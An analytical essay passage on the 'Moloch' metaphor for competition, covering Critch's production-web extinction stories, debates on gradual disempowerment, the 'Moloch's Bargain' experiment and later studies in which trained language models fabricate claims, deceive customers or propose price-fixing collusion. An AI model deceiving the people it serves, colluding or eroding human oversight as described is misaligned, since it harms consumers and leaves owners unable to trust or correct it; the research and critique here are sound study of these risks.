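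Describing selection as an alien god also brings back mental words. *Evolution as alien god*, an entry on LessWrong, calls the god "utterly uncaring" and "monomaniacally focused" on the relative fitness of genes. Being focused on something means having a goal, and Okasha wanted to keep goals out of descriptions of selection. Yudkowsky explains that there are many evolutions, but he ends by describing a single creator he is glad he can outwit. He argues that evolution is at least closer to a god than to pure randomness, which one reader of *An Alien God* doubted. Selection is certainly not random, but a sieve isn't random either, and it has no mind. Alexander borrowed the blind idiot god for his own essay and still wrote that the universe's rulers want us dead.

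The image suits competition between firms even less well. Yudkowsky considers a wasp that paralyses its prey so that its larvae can eat the animal alive. Numbing the pain as well would take the wasp almost no extra effort, but for anyone who wants to plead for this, "There's no one to argue with." A slaughterhouse that saves money by not stunning its animals has a manager. He may say, perhaps rightly, that his rivals would undercut him if he stunned the animals, but anyone can ask him for the figures and then ask a legislature to make his rivals stun theirs too.

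## Andrew Critch's automated economy: a harmful process described without a god

The slaughterhouse manager who says his rivals would undercut him is claiming that, whatever he does, somebody will sell the cheaper meat. The AI researcher Andrew Critch built an account of harmful competition on such claims about replacement. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction although no single person, company or machine is the cause. The stories reminded some of his colleagues of Moloch, and he thinks Alexander's essay arguably belongs to the same line of thought. But he declines to treat the processes in his stories as agents, because he expects that to confuse more than it helps.

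### The production web

In the main story, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language with planning. Technology companies use it to build management software, which analyzes a company's finances and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can direct their staff without them. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so all companies come under pressure to automate. The most automated companies begin to trade with one another in materials, construction, property and utilities, until the group can operate without anything from outside. One of them then develops software that can do engineering, and within a few years most of these companies have replaced all their workers with machines. The workers leave with generous retirement packages. Critch calls this group of companies the production web.

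At first people live well, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. But human-run banks are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies, and regulators can no longer follow the money. Even board members cannot tell whether their companies are serving people or only appeasing them. The courts don't help, because under competition law they consider whether consumers are losing out, and consumers are getting bargains. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down. The companies go on using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, until no humans are left.

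Nobody in the story chooses this ending. Critch then changes who does what and when, but the ending stays the same. In one retelling, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, some banks survive by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries then relax their rules to attract business and their economies boom, so stricter countries either loosen theirs too or lose importance.

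A small calculation shows why one company's refusal to automate might matter so little. Suppose 99 of 100 equal-sized companies automate and grow by 10 per cent a year, while one keeps its human managers and grows by 5 per cent. After 30 years, the company that refused has fallen from 1 per cent of the total to about 0.25 per cent, and the other 99 are still automated. But if keeping human managers reduced its annual growth by only half a percentage point, it would still have 0.87 per cent. The other 99 could then keep human managers too without losing much growth, so the story depends on refusal slowing growth by a lot.

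Critch wrote all the endings himself, so their agreement is no evidence that a real economy would end the same way. One reader objected that Critch assumes a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can turn against a company that replaces its staff.

### Would somebody else have done the same?

Critch calls what the stories have in common a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that reaches much the same result whoever carries out its steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one of the walkers, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because whoever is in front chooses the way and the rest follow, and different people may be in front at different times. Thomas Krendl Gilbert,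 who helped Critch with the idea, explained in a comment that it applies where roles and the structure of a market explain more than particular firms do. He would ask whether there are monopolies, what the regulations are and whether workers have unions.

Critch suggests that a control loop keeps such a process on course by correcting departures as they happen. Walkers who fall behind hurry to catch up, and companies that automate slowly lose business to those that automate fast. He writes that competitive pressure doesn't "care" whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, but he puts the word in quotation marks and warns readers not to treat the process as a person. He could easily have written instead that the order of the job losses makes no difference to the result. The goals objection therefore barely applies here, and the causal tests that showed no third agent behind two water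 firms would presumably show none behind the production web.

Agent-agnosticism suggests a substitution test for any claim that competition, rather than a particular person, produced an outcome. The test is to imagine a different person or company in the same position, with the same information and pressures, and ask whether the outcome would have been the same. If so, the position explains more than the person who held it. If not, an explanation that mentions only competition leaves out somebody who made a difference.

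In the restaurant case, who walks in front hardly affects where the group eats. Another leader might take a different street, but everyone knows where the table is, so they would end up in the same place. The leader does affect the route, so the test needs a definite outcome. The test also covers only the position in question, here the person in front. If one of the group chose the restaurant that afternoon, replacing her might have changed where everyone ate.

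In a story about war from the same essay, by contrast, replacing one person might change the outcome. Two countries watch each other's weapons, and each has promised to destroy the other if attacked. In one version, machines retaliate automatically. In the other, people watch the screens under public orders to retaliate. A fault produces a false alarm, and they obey. Critch counts both versions as one process, in which each side deters a threat with a threat. But a different person at the screen might have doubted the alarm, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. When his system reported American missiles, he told his superiors that the alarm was false.

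Suppose a typical officer has a 90 per cent chance of acting on a false alarm and starting a war, and a sceptical officer has a 10 per cent chance. Over 50 false alarms, even a staff of sceptics has a 99.5 per cent chance of starting a war. If the standoff and the false alarms continue, who is on duty greatly affects whether there is a war this year, but has much less effect on whether there is ever one. Critch is right that the standoff is an essential cause, but a sceptical officer may delay a war long enough for somebody to end the standoff.

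The test can mislead when people use it as an excuse. A getaway driver is still guilty even if the gang had another driver ready. The test also doesn't clear a group just because each member passes it individually. If nine directors vote unanimously for a harmful policy, replacing any one of them changes nothing, but replacing five with people who would vote against it defeats the policy. The result also depends on who the substitute is. If a company promotes only people who put growth first, each executive would have acted like the last, and this reflects the company's promotions as well as its market.

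### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), thought the production web described a more ordinary failure. In an exchange under the essay, he asked why a company would maximise production if the machines running it served its shareholders. Competition may force a company to produce and reinvest as much as it can, but that doesn't determine what the owners do with the proceeds. People already make many things only as a means to something else, and most of that work eventually produces something people want. He also asked why an automated chief executive that served its board wouldn't warn the directors about what was coming.

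Critch answered that the directors would already have given up the meetings. At first the automated chief executive reports to them regularly and they correct it. Then they find the meetings slow the company down, and tell it to carry on without them. It warns that they will dislike more of its decisions, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Like the bakers who worked Sundays, every board wishes the others would stop, but none manages to arrange it.

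He also objected to calling a system simply aligned or misaligned, because alignment comes in degrees and small shortfalls can add up. If a machine has a 99.99 per cent chance of making each decision as its owners would wish, it has only a 37 per cent chance of getting 10,000 decisions in a row right, and almost none of getting a million right. This arithmetic shows how often something will go wrong, but not that the errors will accumulate. Owners who learn of an error can correct it, so Critch's argument depends on the cancelled meetings.

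Christiano was not persuaded. To him, a machine that keeps its owner content from day to day while moving further from what she really wants is a standard example of misalignment. He also thought that looking after people would cost a company very little. He estimated that if one owner reinvested 95 per cent of her income and spent the rest on human needs, while everyone else reinvested 99 per cent, her share of the world's wealth would fall by about half as the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share reinvested, the loss is smaller, at about 31 per cent.

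Critch agreed that the disadvantage was tiny in the long run but expected it to matter in the early years. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. Inside one of them, a group that cares only about efficiency gradually becomes dominant, and the rival culture copies it to keep up. Eventually the productive parts of both cultures work together so well that they overwhelm the people they were meant to serve. Christiano asked for an example. If an American widget company gave its methods away to Chinese competitors, it would lose money and shrink, so competition would seem to select against the cooperation Critch was predicting. Critch replied that companies could still strike deals that benefited both sides. That is true, but it doesn't explain why companies would reach such deals more easily than governments.

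Another participant, the researcher Carl Shulman, thought governments would step in. By his figures, the United States, its main allies and China account for about 40 per cent of the world's economy and a larger share of its AI and computing industries. They have also avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons so far. He thought that if their AI advisers honestly told them everyone was about to die, there would be few enough governments involved to reach an agreement, and they would have the money to pay for it. Critch still put the chance of extinction through a race between cultures at 10 per cent or more this century.

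Critch explains why people in charge might choose to weaken their own control, which Christiano's diagnosis leaves out. In his story, a board tells its machine to skip the meetings, and the machine warns of the drawbacks and obeys. The board does this because it is competing with other boards. Competition has a harder time explaining the later steps. Owners who are running out of drinking water have every reason to call a meeting, and a company that carries on regardless has stopped doing what its owners want. Competition can explain why oversight weakens, but the extinction at the end of the story also seems to require machines that ignore or mislead the people they work for.

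Rohin Shah, who summarised the essay for an AI alignment newsletter, likewise thought the story relied on both failures and would stop being plausible if people largely fixed either one. Critch agreed. He had said that someone who focuses on the agents would try to give all of them a strong preference for keeping people alive and in control, while someone who focuses on the process would try to reduce the competitive pressure or introduce more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other.

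Critch's description of the process is most useful for predicting which remedies will fail. It implies that if a government makes only one company restore its monthly board meetings, that company will lose business and the other boards will carry on as before. If the government makes every company restore them, no company will fall behind its domestic rivals by complying, though foreign companies may still gain. Regulators could try both rules in different industries and compare the results. The claim that "Moloch wants us to automate" gives no reason to expect different results from the two rules. By this standard, Critch has a good answer to the cause objection, as long as he can say how large the penalty for refusing to automate is in a given industry.

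### Can an economy be aligned?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, count the production web among the forerunners of their argument, which covers culture and government as well as business. They argue that people could permanently lose control of their civilisation through many small steps, without any machine plotting to seize it. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today. This is partly because people deliberately steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think it is more because none of these systems can run without people.

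About 60 per cent of American national income has gone to workers for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies therefore need people to make things and to buy them. States need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives them a reason to educate their citizens and listen to them. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. The spread of harmful ideas is also limited, because a community that adopts a sufficiently destructive one will fail and the idea will disappear with it. If AI can do the work, generate taxable profits, staff the police and spread the ideas, all these reasons to look after people become weaker.

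A remedy in one system can create a weakness in another. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and gives the money to citizens who have lost their jobs, those citizens can buy food, but they depend on a government that no longer needs them.

Kulveit and colleagues describe such systems as more or less "aligned", a word that AI researchers usually apply to machines with goals. The word doesn't by itself imply that the systems are agents, because they define alignment as the degree to which a system satisfies what people want. Under that definition, a bus timetable could be badly aligned without having any goals. In their conclusion, they also identify the cause as "individuals and institutions following their local incentives".

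Other sentences go further, such as the warning that states might become "self-serving entities" that regard people as threats or inconveniences. This could be literally true, because a state's officials collect information, adopt aims and act on them, so the state can meet List and Pettit's conditions for an agent. The comparison of people to cattle on an industrial farm, subject to "economic forces optimized for purposes beyond their understanding," is harder to accept because it doesn't identify whose purposes these are. If they belong to the AI systems, those systems are not serving their owners. If they belong to the owners, a few people have taken control from the rest. If they belong to the economy itself, the comparison treats the economy as an agent and is open to the same objection as the Moloch metaphor.

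### Kings, tax collectors and railway gauges

Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, reached a similar dilemma. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he argues that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned machines or end with power in the hands of a few people. When wages disappear, income goes to the machines' owners, who are human. The leaders of the main countries and AI companies number perhaps a few dozen. If their machines gave them accurate information, they would see the danger coming, and they would be few enough to agree on a response. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

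Kulveit replied in the comments that the people at the top of large institutions don't really control them. A government's AI would serve the government as an institution, and the nominal head might serve that institution more than direct it. He pointed to Britain's tax authority, which still collects money in the king's name although the king has very little say in how it is spent. Davidson asked why the people in office wouldn't notice what was happening and change the machines' goals. One of Kulveit's co-authors suggested that a leader might accept a bargain that left him rich and powerful for a century and his AI in charge afterwards. If enough leaders did this, the others would have to follow to keep up.

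This last reply makes the argument more plausible, but does so by putting a choice back into it. Another reader did the same to the example of the king, pointing out that Parliament's supporters fought Charles I and beheaded him, that James II's opponents overthrew him, and that later kings gave up what power was left partly because they knew what had happened to their predecessors. English kings did not lose their power through a gradual drift that nobody noticed. "Institutions outgrew the monarch" may be a fair summary of three centuries, but it leaves out the people who took the power and why they wanted it.

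The dispute over property is more evenly matched. Davidson expects people to live on the income from what they own, while Kulveit answers that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Someone replying on Kulveit's behalf added that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. This danger exists even if every machine obeys its owner. But it is most serious for people with little property and no job, so it supports Davidson's prediction that a few people will gain power at the expense of the rest. Davidson accepts that this could happen without a coup, if the people at the top let competition take its course.

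In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) makes a broader criticism. He complains that accounts like Kulveit's include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that holds it back, and that they show society sliding towards disaster while people look on. He expects organised resistance instead, and points to the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the American screenwriters who struck for rules on the use of AI. He admits that the Luddites' direct effect was often short-lived.

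The complaint is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, boycotts and revolutions, but they expect AI to weaken all of them, since a strike has little force when a machine can do the job. They are less clear about what people will do before that point. Workers can bargain best while companies still need them, so the result may depend on whether they organise in time. An account that begins after workers have lost their leverage leaves out that possibility.

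One of Jedlička's examples shows where a decision can still matter. In the 1840s British railway companies were building lines of different widths, and Parliament settled the dispute with the Gauge Act of 1846. Most of the track already had the winning width, so a different set of members would probably have chosen the same one. By the substitution test, the members were replaceable but Parliament was not, because no single company could have set a standard for all the others. Critch could accept this example, since he too recommends changing the conditions for everyone at once, but it adds that somebody must have the authority to do so and must use it.

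### Who started it, and who gains

Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Those who want to go through may also pay somebody else to open it. In the fastest of Critch's stories, a company called CoinMart has a clear motive for doing so. It invents a digital currency, GasCoin, which will be worth more if people use it more, so it gives away software that lets automated organisations negotiate deals in GasCoin. The organisations multiply, buy up land and factories, and eventually cover the Earth with machinery.

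Critch summarizes such stories by saying that competitive pressures led to processes which gradually excluded people. This is accurate, but it omits CoinMart, whose directors released the software to make their currency more valuable, and the governments that relaxed their rules in the slower version and enjoyed a boom as a result. Critch's other summary, which focuses on the agents, includes them only among the "numerous agents" who each played a part. Someone who read only these summaries would not know that some agents had started the process while others had merely been unable to keep out of it.

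We can use the substitution test to judge how much CoinMart mattered. If three rivals were about to release similar software, replacing CoinMart's directors would have delayed the disaster by only a few weeks. If nobody else was close, the directors may have caused it. An investigator could find out which by looking at what the rivals were working on at the time. But even in the first case the directors own the GasCoin, so a government that wanted to compensate the workers who lost their jobs would know whom to tax.

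## The "Moloch's Bargain" experiment: what competition consisted of

In October 2025, Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University tried to measure what competition does to AI systems, which Critch had only been able to imagine. In *Moloch's Bargain*, they trained language models to win customers, votes and likes. The models usually became more persuasive, and in most of the tests they also became less truthful. El and Zou took the name from Alexander's essay and defined the bargain as "competitive success achieved at the cost of alignment".

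### Three contests and a simulated audience

In the sales task, a model read an Amazon product description and wrote a one-paragraph pitch. In the election task, it read a congressional candidate's biography and wrote a short campaign speech. In the social media task, it read a news article and wrote a post meant to get as many likes as possible. All three prompts included an instruction to stay faithful to the source. El and Zou used two small models whose weights anyone can download, Qwen3-8B from Alibaba and Llama-3.1-8B from Meta.

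The audience was a third model, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, playing a cast of characters that included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the embittered actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. Each character read two texts and had to choose between them by buying, voting or liking.

El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, a model writes several versions of a text, the audience picks its favourite, and the researchers train the model further on the winners. The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what audience members will say about each version. Each trained model then competed against the same model without this training.

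To measure harm, El and Zou had another model, gpt-4o, answer a fixed question about each text. In sales, the question was roughly whether the pitch involved conduct that American law would treat as unfair or deceptive. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. "Disinformation" meant any number that was not in the source, such as a death toll of 80 where the article had said at least 78. This measure would miss a false statement without a number in it, and would count a correct figure from outside the source. For each of five questions, El and Zou compared gpt-4o's answers with human judgments on 20 texts. The answers matched on 18 texts for four of the questions and on 16 for the fifth, about encouraging unsafe behaviour.

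### What the percentages are percentages of

According to the abstract, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. A 4.9% increase in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. A 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour.

The gains and harms are measured on different scales. A gain is in percentage points above an even split, so "6.3%" means the audience chose the trained model's pitch about 56 times in 100. The harms are relative changes, mostly from low starting rates. The table gives those rates and the same trained model's gain.

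| Harm in the abstract | Before training | After training | Model and method | Its gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive marketing, +14.0% | 2.3% | 2.6% | Llama, text feedback | 5.9 |
| Election disinformation, +22.3% | 5.7% | 7.0% | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 2.4 |
| Populist rhetoric, +12.5% | 26.7% | 30.0% | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 2.4 |
| Social media disinformation, +188.6% | 1.7% | 4.8% | Qwen, text feedback | 7.5 |
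| Harmful encouragement, +16.3% | 1.6% | 1.9% | Qwen, text feedback | 7.5 |

In the abstract, only the social media figures pair a gain with harms from the same trained model. The 6.3% gain in sales came from the Llama model trained by rejection fine-tuning, whose deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%. The 4.9% gain in votes came from Llama trained with text feedback, while the election harms came from Qwen. Matching each gain with harms from the same model doesn't always make the results look milder, since the Llama model with the 4.9% gain produced 26.2% more disinformation.

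The evidence for the 14.0% increase is weak. El and Zou ran each test three times. The untrained model's rates were 1.76, 2.54 and 2.54 per cent, and the trained model's were 2.73, 2.54 and 2.54, so the whole increase comes from one run. The 188.6% increase is much better supported, because the rate roughly tripled in every run, but it applies only to Qwen. Llama's disinformation on social media fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent while its likes rose. Even after training, Qwen invented numbers less often than Llama did.

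El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. The models again became more persuasive, but harm decreased in 7 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and type of harm, compared with 2 of 20 with the first audience. Populist rhetoric and deceptive marketing rose with both audiences, while election disinformation didn't change on average with the second. El and Zou accept that the strength of the effect depends on the audience and the type of harm.

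I don't think the results show a bargain, in the sense of honesty traded for success. In the case with the 14.0% rise, about 3 more pitches in every 1,000 were deceptive. Even if every one of those turned a certain loss into a sale, they would explain only 0.3 of the 5.9 points gained. Unless gpt-4o missed most of the deception, the rest of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps livelier pitches. In another case, Qwen's deceptive marketing rose by 57% under rejection fine-tuning, but its sales rose by less than a tenth of a point.

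A test with human readers has the same limitation. El and Zou showed pairs of pitches for 49 products to people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2 per cent). This is good evidence that the gain in sales carries over to people. But at the measured rate, only about one of the 49 pitches would have been deceptive, so the test can't show whether people reward deception.

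They ran no such test for likes, where the simulation may be less reliable. *Too Good to Be Real* (2026) compared real answers on an online platform with answers that language models wrote to attract different levels of engagement. When aiming for more engagement, the models added evidence and step-by-step explanation, but the answers that engaged real users tended to be more emotional.

### Who chose what

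El and Zou counted whichever text the audience picked as the better one. They told the models to be truthful but left truthfulness out of the reward, so a model was not penalized for ignoring the instruction. Each simulated audience member had to choose one of two texts and could not reject both. Nobody in the simulation returned a product or complained after discovering a lie. El and Zou note that real users might punish fabrications, which would reduce the problem.

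These are reasonable choices for researchers studying what such training does. A company that made them to sell more watch cases would have less excuse, particularly now that the results are public. OpenAI also had a choice. When El and Zou tried to train one of its models on the election task, its system rejected the job as unsafe, though it accepted the sales and social media tasks.

Another team with the same objective would probably have got similar results, so by the substitution test it matters little that El and Zou ran the training. The objective matters much more, as a later experiment confirms. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to persuade and then tried several ways of keeping them honest. Combining guidance on honest persuasion with a reward penalty for dishonest methods worked best.

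El and Zou can fairly answer that nobody told their models to deceive anyone. They prompted the models to be honest, and the harm still increased in most of the tests with the first audience. Selection can do this without anyone intending it. Suppose that 2 per cent of a model's drafts contain an invented detail, and that such a draft beats an honest one 60 per cent of the time. If the audience compares drafts in random pairs, about 2.4 per cent of the winners will contain an invention, which is a fifth more than before. Training on the winners then makes the model more likely to invent details. "Pressure" is a fair word for this, but its direction depends on the audience. If the inventive draft won only 40 per cent of the time, the share among the winners would fall to 1.6 per cent.

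### Approval without a rival

El and Zou's models learned from an audience's choices between drafts. The untrained model they later faced never changed its approach in response, so rivalry in the usual sense, where each seller reacts to the other, played no part. A baker with the only shop on her street could learn to mislead her customers in much the same way. She could put one sign in her window on Monday and another on Tuesday, and keep whichever brought in more people, even if it described yesterday's bread as fresh.

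The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of seeking approval from the effect of having rivals. Separating them would require one version with an audience but no competing seller, and another in which the sellers adapt to each other. Several studies from 2026 come closer to one of these versions.

Wei and colleagues trained language models as prosecutors without a rival, using records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London. Another language model was the juror, and there was no defence lawyer. The reward depended almost entirely on how far the juror moved towards conviction. One of the prosecutors was Qwen3-8B, which El and Zou had also used. When the juror started out doubtful, the number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Training on approval is therefore enough to produce the effect. Some of the inventions were apparently mistakes rather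 than lies, since the models also became worse at identifying which of their own claims had no basis in the evidence.

Training may not even be necessary to produce this effect. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested how eight models assessed ambiguous safety reports at an imaginary manufacturer. Adding an instruction to maximise profitability and a reminder to avoid both needless alarms and missed risks cut the share of cases the models referred to the board from 74.4 to 60.5 per cent. The scenario included no competitor. Three of the eight models became barely more willing to dismiss the risks, so a company's choice of model also matters.

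The best evidence that rivalry adds something comes from Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*. They built a marketplace in which language models write product listings after seeing what their rivals have written. They report that the models made up very little when a merchant's product differed from the others, and much more when several merchants sold the same thing, though they mention this while describing the set-up and give no figures. Telling the models to be honest didn't help much. Lowering a seller's reputation score in response to customer complaints reduced the fabrication considerably when the model was also reminded to reconsider after its score fell. The rivals were still there, so the amount of lying depended partly on rules that the marketplace's owner could change.

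*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) provides evidence for both sides. In its simulation, when sellers had only their reputations at stake, they deceived buyers about as often in a price war as when they faced higher fees or debts. When the market also used warrants, deception almost disappeared under the fees and debts but not in the price war.

In other experiments, rivals respond to each other, but these experiments can't show what the rivalry contributed. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) let two bidders for a contract revise their strategies after seeing each other's moves. Deception increased, but 84 to 94 per cent of single bids written without permission to deceive already contained at least one false claim.

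Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied 2,583 emails between models running rival vending machines for a simulated year. They classed 12.6 per cent of the emails as misaligned, mostly because of false claims. A model that had recently received such an email from a rival had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back. About a fifth of the misaligned emails proposed or hinted at collusion, such as price fixing, which is an attempt to escape competition. Li and colleagues also had the same models run a business alone, but they compared only results such as profit, so the comparison doesn't show whether the models would have been more honest without rivals.

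El and Zou's models were also small, and newer ones may behave differently. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B deceived customers without being told to in many kinds of service work, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rarely did so in most of them.

### What the god adds to the title

Part of El and Zou's data does suggest a trap. In sales, each of the two trained versions of Llama beat the untrained one by about 6 points, but when they faced each other, the result was within half a point of an even split. Suppose two shops use these models. Each gains by training its model if the other doesn't, but once both have trained, they divide the customers as before, with slightly more deceptive pitches. If the shops would rather be honest, they are in the same position as the two bakers who both open on Sundays. El and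 Zou didn't study whether real companies would train their models this way or could agree not to.

The name Moloch suggests such a trap to readers who know Alexander's essay, so it draws their attention to the part of the story that the experiment didn't test. Other readers may be puzzled by the name. At Language Log, Mark Liberman recommended the paper but spent most of his post asking why the bargain was with Moloch, when the Bible also condemns the worship of Baal, Dagon and the golden calf. He found the answer only when he noticed Alexander's essay in the bibliography. Liberman thinks the evolutionary forces in the essay apply to AI agents exactly as they do to people. The experiment supports this view for selection by an audience.

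A news summary from DeepLearning.AI had the plainer title *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, which is less memorable but identifies something a company does and could do differently. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses the technical term "reward overoptimization" for a similar problem, in which a model's score keeps rising while the quality it was supposed to measure gets worse. El and Zou's title has the advantage of conveying that companies may have a reason to continue even when they know about the harm.

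The name didn't help one of Liberman's readers, an editor called Julian, who mocked the "spurious precision" of 188.6%. He asked whether anyone more expert could say if the paper was sound, and whether its main points could be put in ordinary language. Another reader agreed about the decimal places, but nobody in the thread answered either question.

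## Max Tegmark on why AI companies did not pause in 2023, and who gets the blame

Two years before El and Zou named a laboratory result after Moloch, Max Tegmark used the name to explain the behavior of the heads of AI companies. Tegmark is a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that studies the dangers and benefits of new technology. In March 2023 the institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in the development of the most powerful AI systems. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and its chatbot ChatGPT had already helped to set off a race between Microsoft and Google to release something similar, according to GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023). Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the letter, which later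 passed 30,000 signatures, but no pause followed.

### Two remarks with the god and one without

Tegmark discussed the letter that April with the podcaster Lex Fridman, and the episode's page links to Alexander's essay on Moloch. In a clip titled *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*, Tegmark says that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both acknowledged great risks and want to slow down once the technology becomes frightening. But he says they are stuck, because "Moloch is forcing them to go a little faster than they're comfortable with". He immediately explains that he means commercial pressure.

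Later in the clip he says that people like to point fingers at other people, "but it's really Moloch" and the algorithms. This remark is about social media, not about the pause or AI executives. Tegmark has just said that there is much more hatred in the country than there used to be and people can't even agree on who won the last election. The people pointing fingers therefore seem to be citizens who blame one another for the hatred, and he is telling them to look at the companies' software instead.

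Tegmark does go on to excuse the social media companies, though. In his account, Moloch set them against each other, and none could adopt a less "creepy" algorithm without losing revenue to the rest. But a minute or two earlier he had described a human motive. He said the companies' systems learned that making users angry keeps them looking at the screen, and that the companies used this to make money from advertising, not out of evil. A company that gave up some revenue for a calmer product might still stay in business, depending on how much it lost, which Tegmark doesn't estimate.

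In September 2023 Tegmark explained the AI companies' conduct again, this time without mentioning Moloch. He told The Guardian (2023) that many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause but "were trapped in this race to the bottom against each other". He concluded that "no company can pause alone." He hadn't expected the letter to stop them, but he considered it a success because it had made alarm about AI respectable. The United States Senate had since questioned technology executives, and the British government was about to hold a summit on AI safety.

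The goals objection doesn't apply to the September version, because calling competition a race to the bottom doesn't give it goals. The other two objections still apply. The letter asked the leading companies to agree to pause together, and urged governments to impose a pause if they couldn't agree. "No company can pause alone" explains why OpenAI didn't stop while Google carried on, but not why the two failed to reach an agreement, or why their leaders didn't publicly ask for a law. Perhaps they distrusted each other, feared foreign rivals, or thought that competition law forbade such a deal, or perhaps some of them didn't want to stop.

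Tegmark's evidence that company leaders wanted to pause is what they told him in private. But a chief executive risks nothing by telling an organiser of the letter that he would gladly pause if his rivals did, as long as those rivals are carrying on. A published promise to pause once certain named competitors had made the same promise would be much better evidence. Like the fish farmers' contract, it would bind nobody until everybody had signed, so a leader who meant what he said would have no reason to refuse.

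### What the leaders believed

Tegmark told Fridman he was very confident that anyone who soon built artificial general intelligence, a machine roughly as capable as a person at any mental task, would lose control of it, including the winner of the race. If the companies' leaders had been equally confident, they would seem to have had little reason to compete, because winning would not have benefited them. So whether they were in a trap, and what kind, depends on how dangerous they thought the technology was.

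Suppose there are two companies, and each leader counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100 points. A company that continues while its rival pauses takes 5 points' worth of business from that rival. A worried leader puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10 per cent if one company continues and 12 per cent if both do. A less worried leader puts those chances at 1 per cent and 1.2 per cent.

| What the companies do | Worried leader's expected points | Less worried leader's expected points |
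|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| Only hers continues | −5 | 4 |
| Only hers pauses | −15 | −6 |
| Both continue | −12 | −1.2 |

Two less worried leaders are in the same position as the bakers. Each does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so both end up at −1.2 when they could have had 0. Two worried leaders are more like the citizens of Alexander's country of electric shocks. Each continues if the other does, since −12 is better than −15, but would rather stop if the other has stopped. A leader who sees no danger loses nothing when both companies continue, so as she sees it, she isn't in a trap.

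Each case needs a different remedy. Worried leaders may need only a reliable way to check that the other company has stopped. Less worried leaders need a penalty, which in this example has to exceed 4.8 points, the most that either can gain by continuing. Leaders who see no danger will probably oppose any rule, so a government would have to impose one. Tegmark proposed in September that no company should build a more powerful model until it could meet agreed safety standards. That might work in all three cases if a government enforced it. But "Moloch is forcing them" fits the first two cases equally well, and a listener may easily apply it to the third. The cause objection matters a great deal here, because a campaigner who mistakes the third case for the first will waste time arranging meetings.

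### A word in place of an account of capitalism

The interview annoyed the sociologist Mark Carrigan (2023), who asked on his blog why people who fear that AI could wipe out humanity won't discuss capitalism. He found it strange that Tegmark, whom he considers an ultra-rationalist, explained competition between capitalist firms with a figure from folklore rather than with political economy, or even ordinary economics. Carrigan allows that Tegmark sometimes uses "Moloch" basically as a synonym for capitalist competition. At other times, he thinks, Tegmark uses the name mystically and treats people's destructive motives as signs of Moloch's influence. Carrigan is fairly sure that Tegmark believes Moloch is a real force in society, not an allegory.

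That last charge is hard to sustain. Tegmark mentions commercial pressure alongside Moloch. He also told Fridman that people do good or bad things mainly because of their situations, not because some are born with an "evil gene". He thinks we can create incentives that make money and also bring out the best in people. These are the views of someone who uses Moloch as shorthand for incentives. The definition Carrigan quotes, in which Moloch is an accelerating race towards a goal that guarantees our destruction, comes from Daniel Miessler's blog post *Moloch: The Most Dangerous Idea*, not from Tegmark.

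Carrigan's complaint about motives is stronger. In a line he quotes from the interview, Moloch is tricking us, and although we see the trick, "we still have no choice but to fall for it". If people have no choice, their motives aren't needed to explain what they do, and nobody can blame them for having bad ones. The line also conflicts with the letter, which asked people to do something that would be impossible if the line were true.

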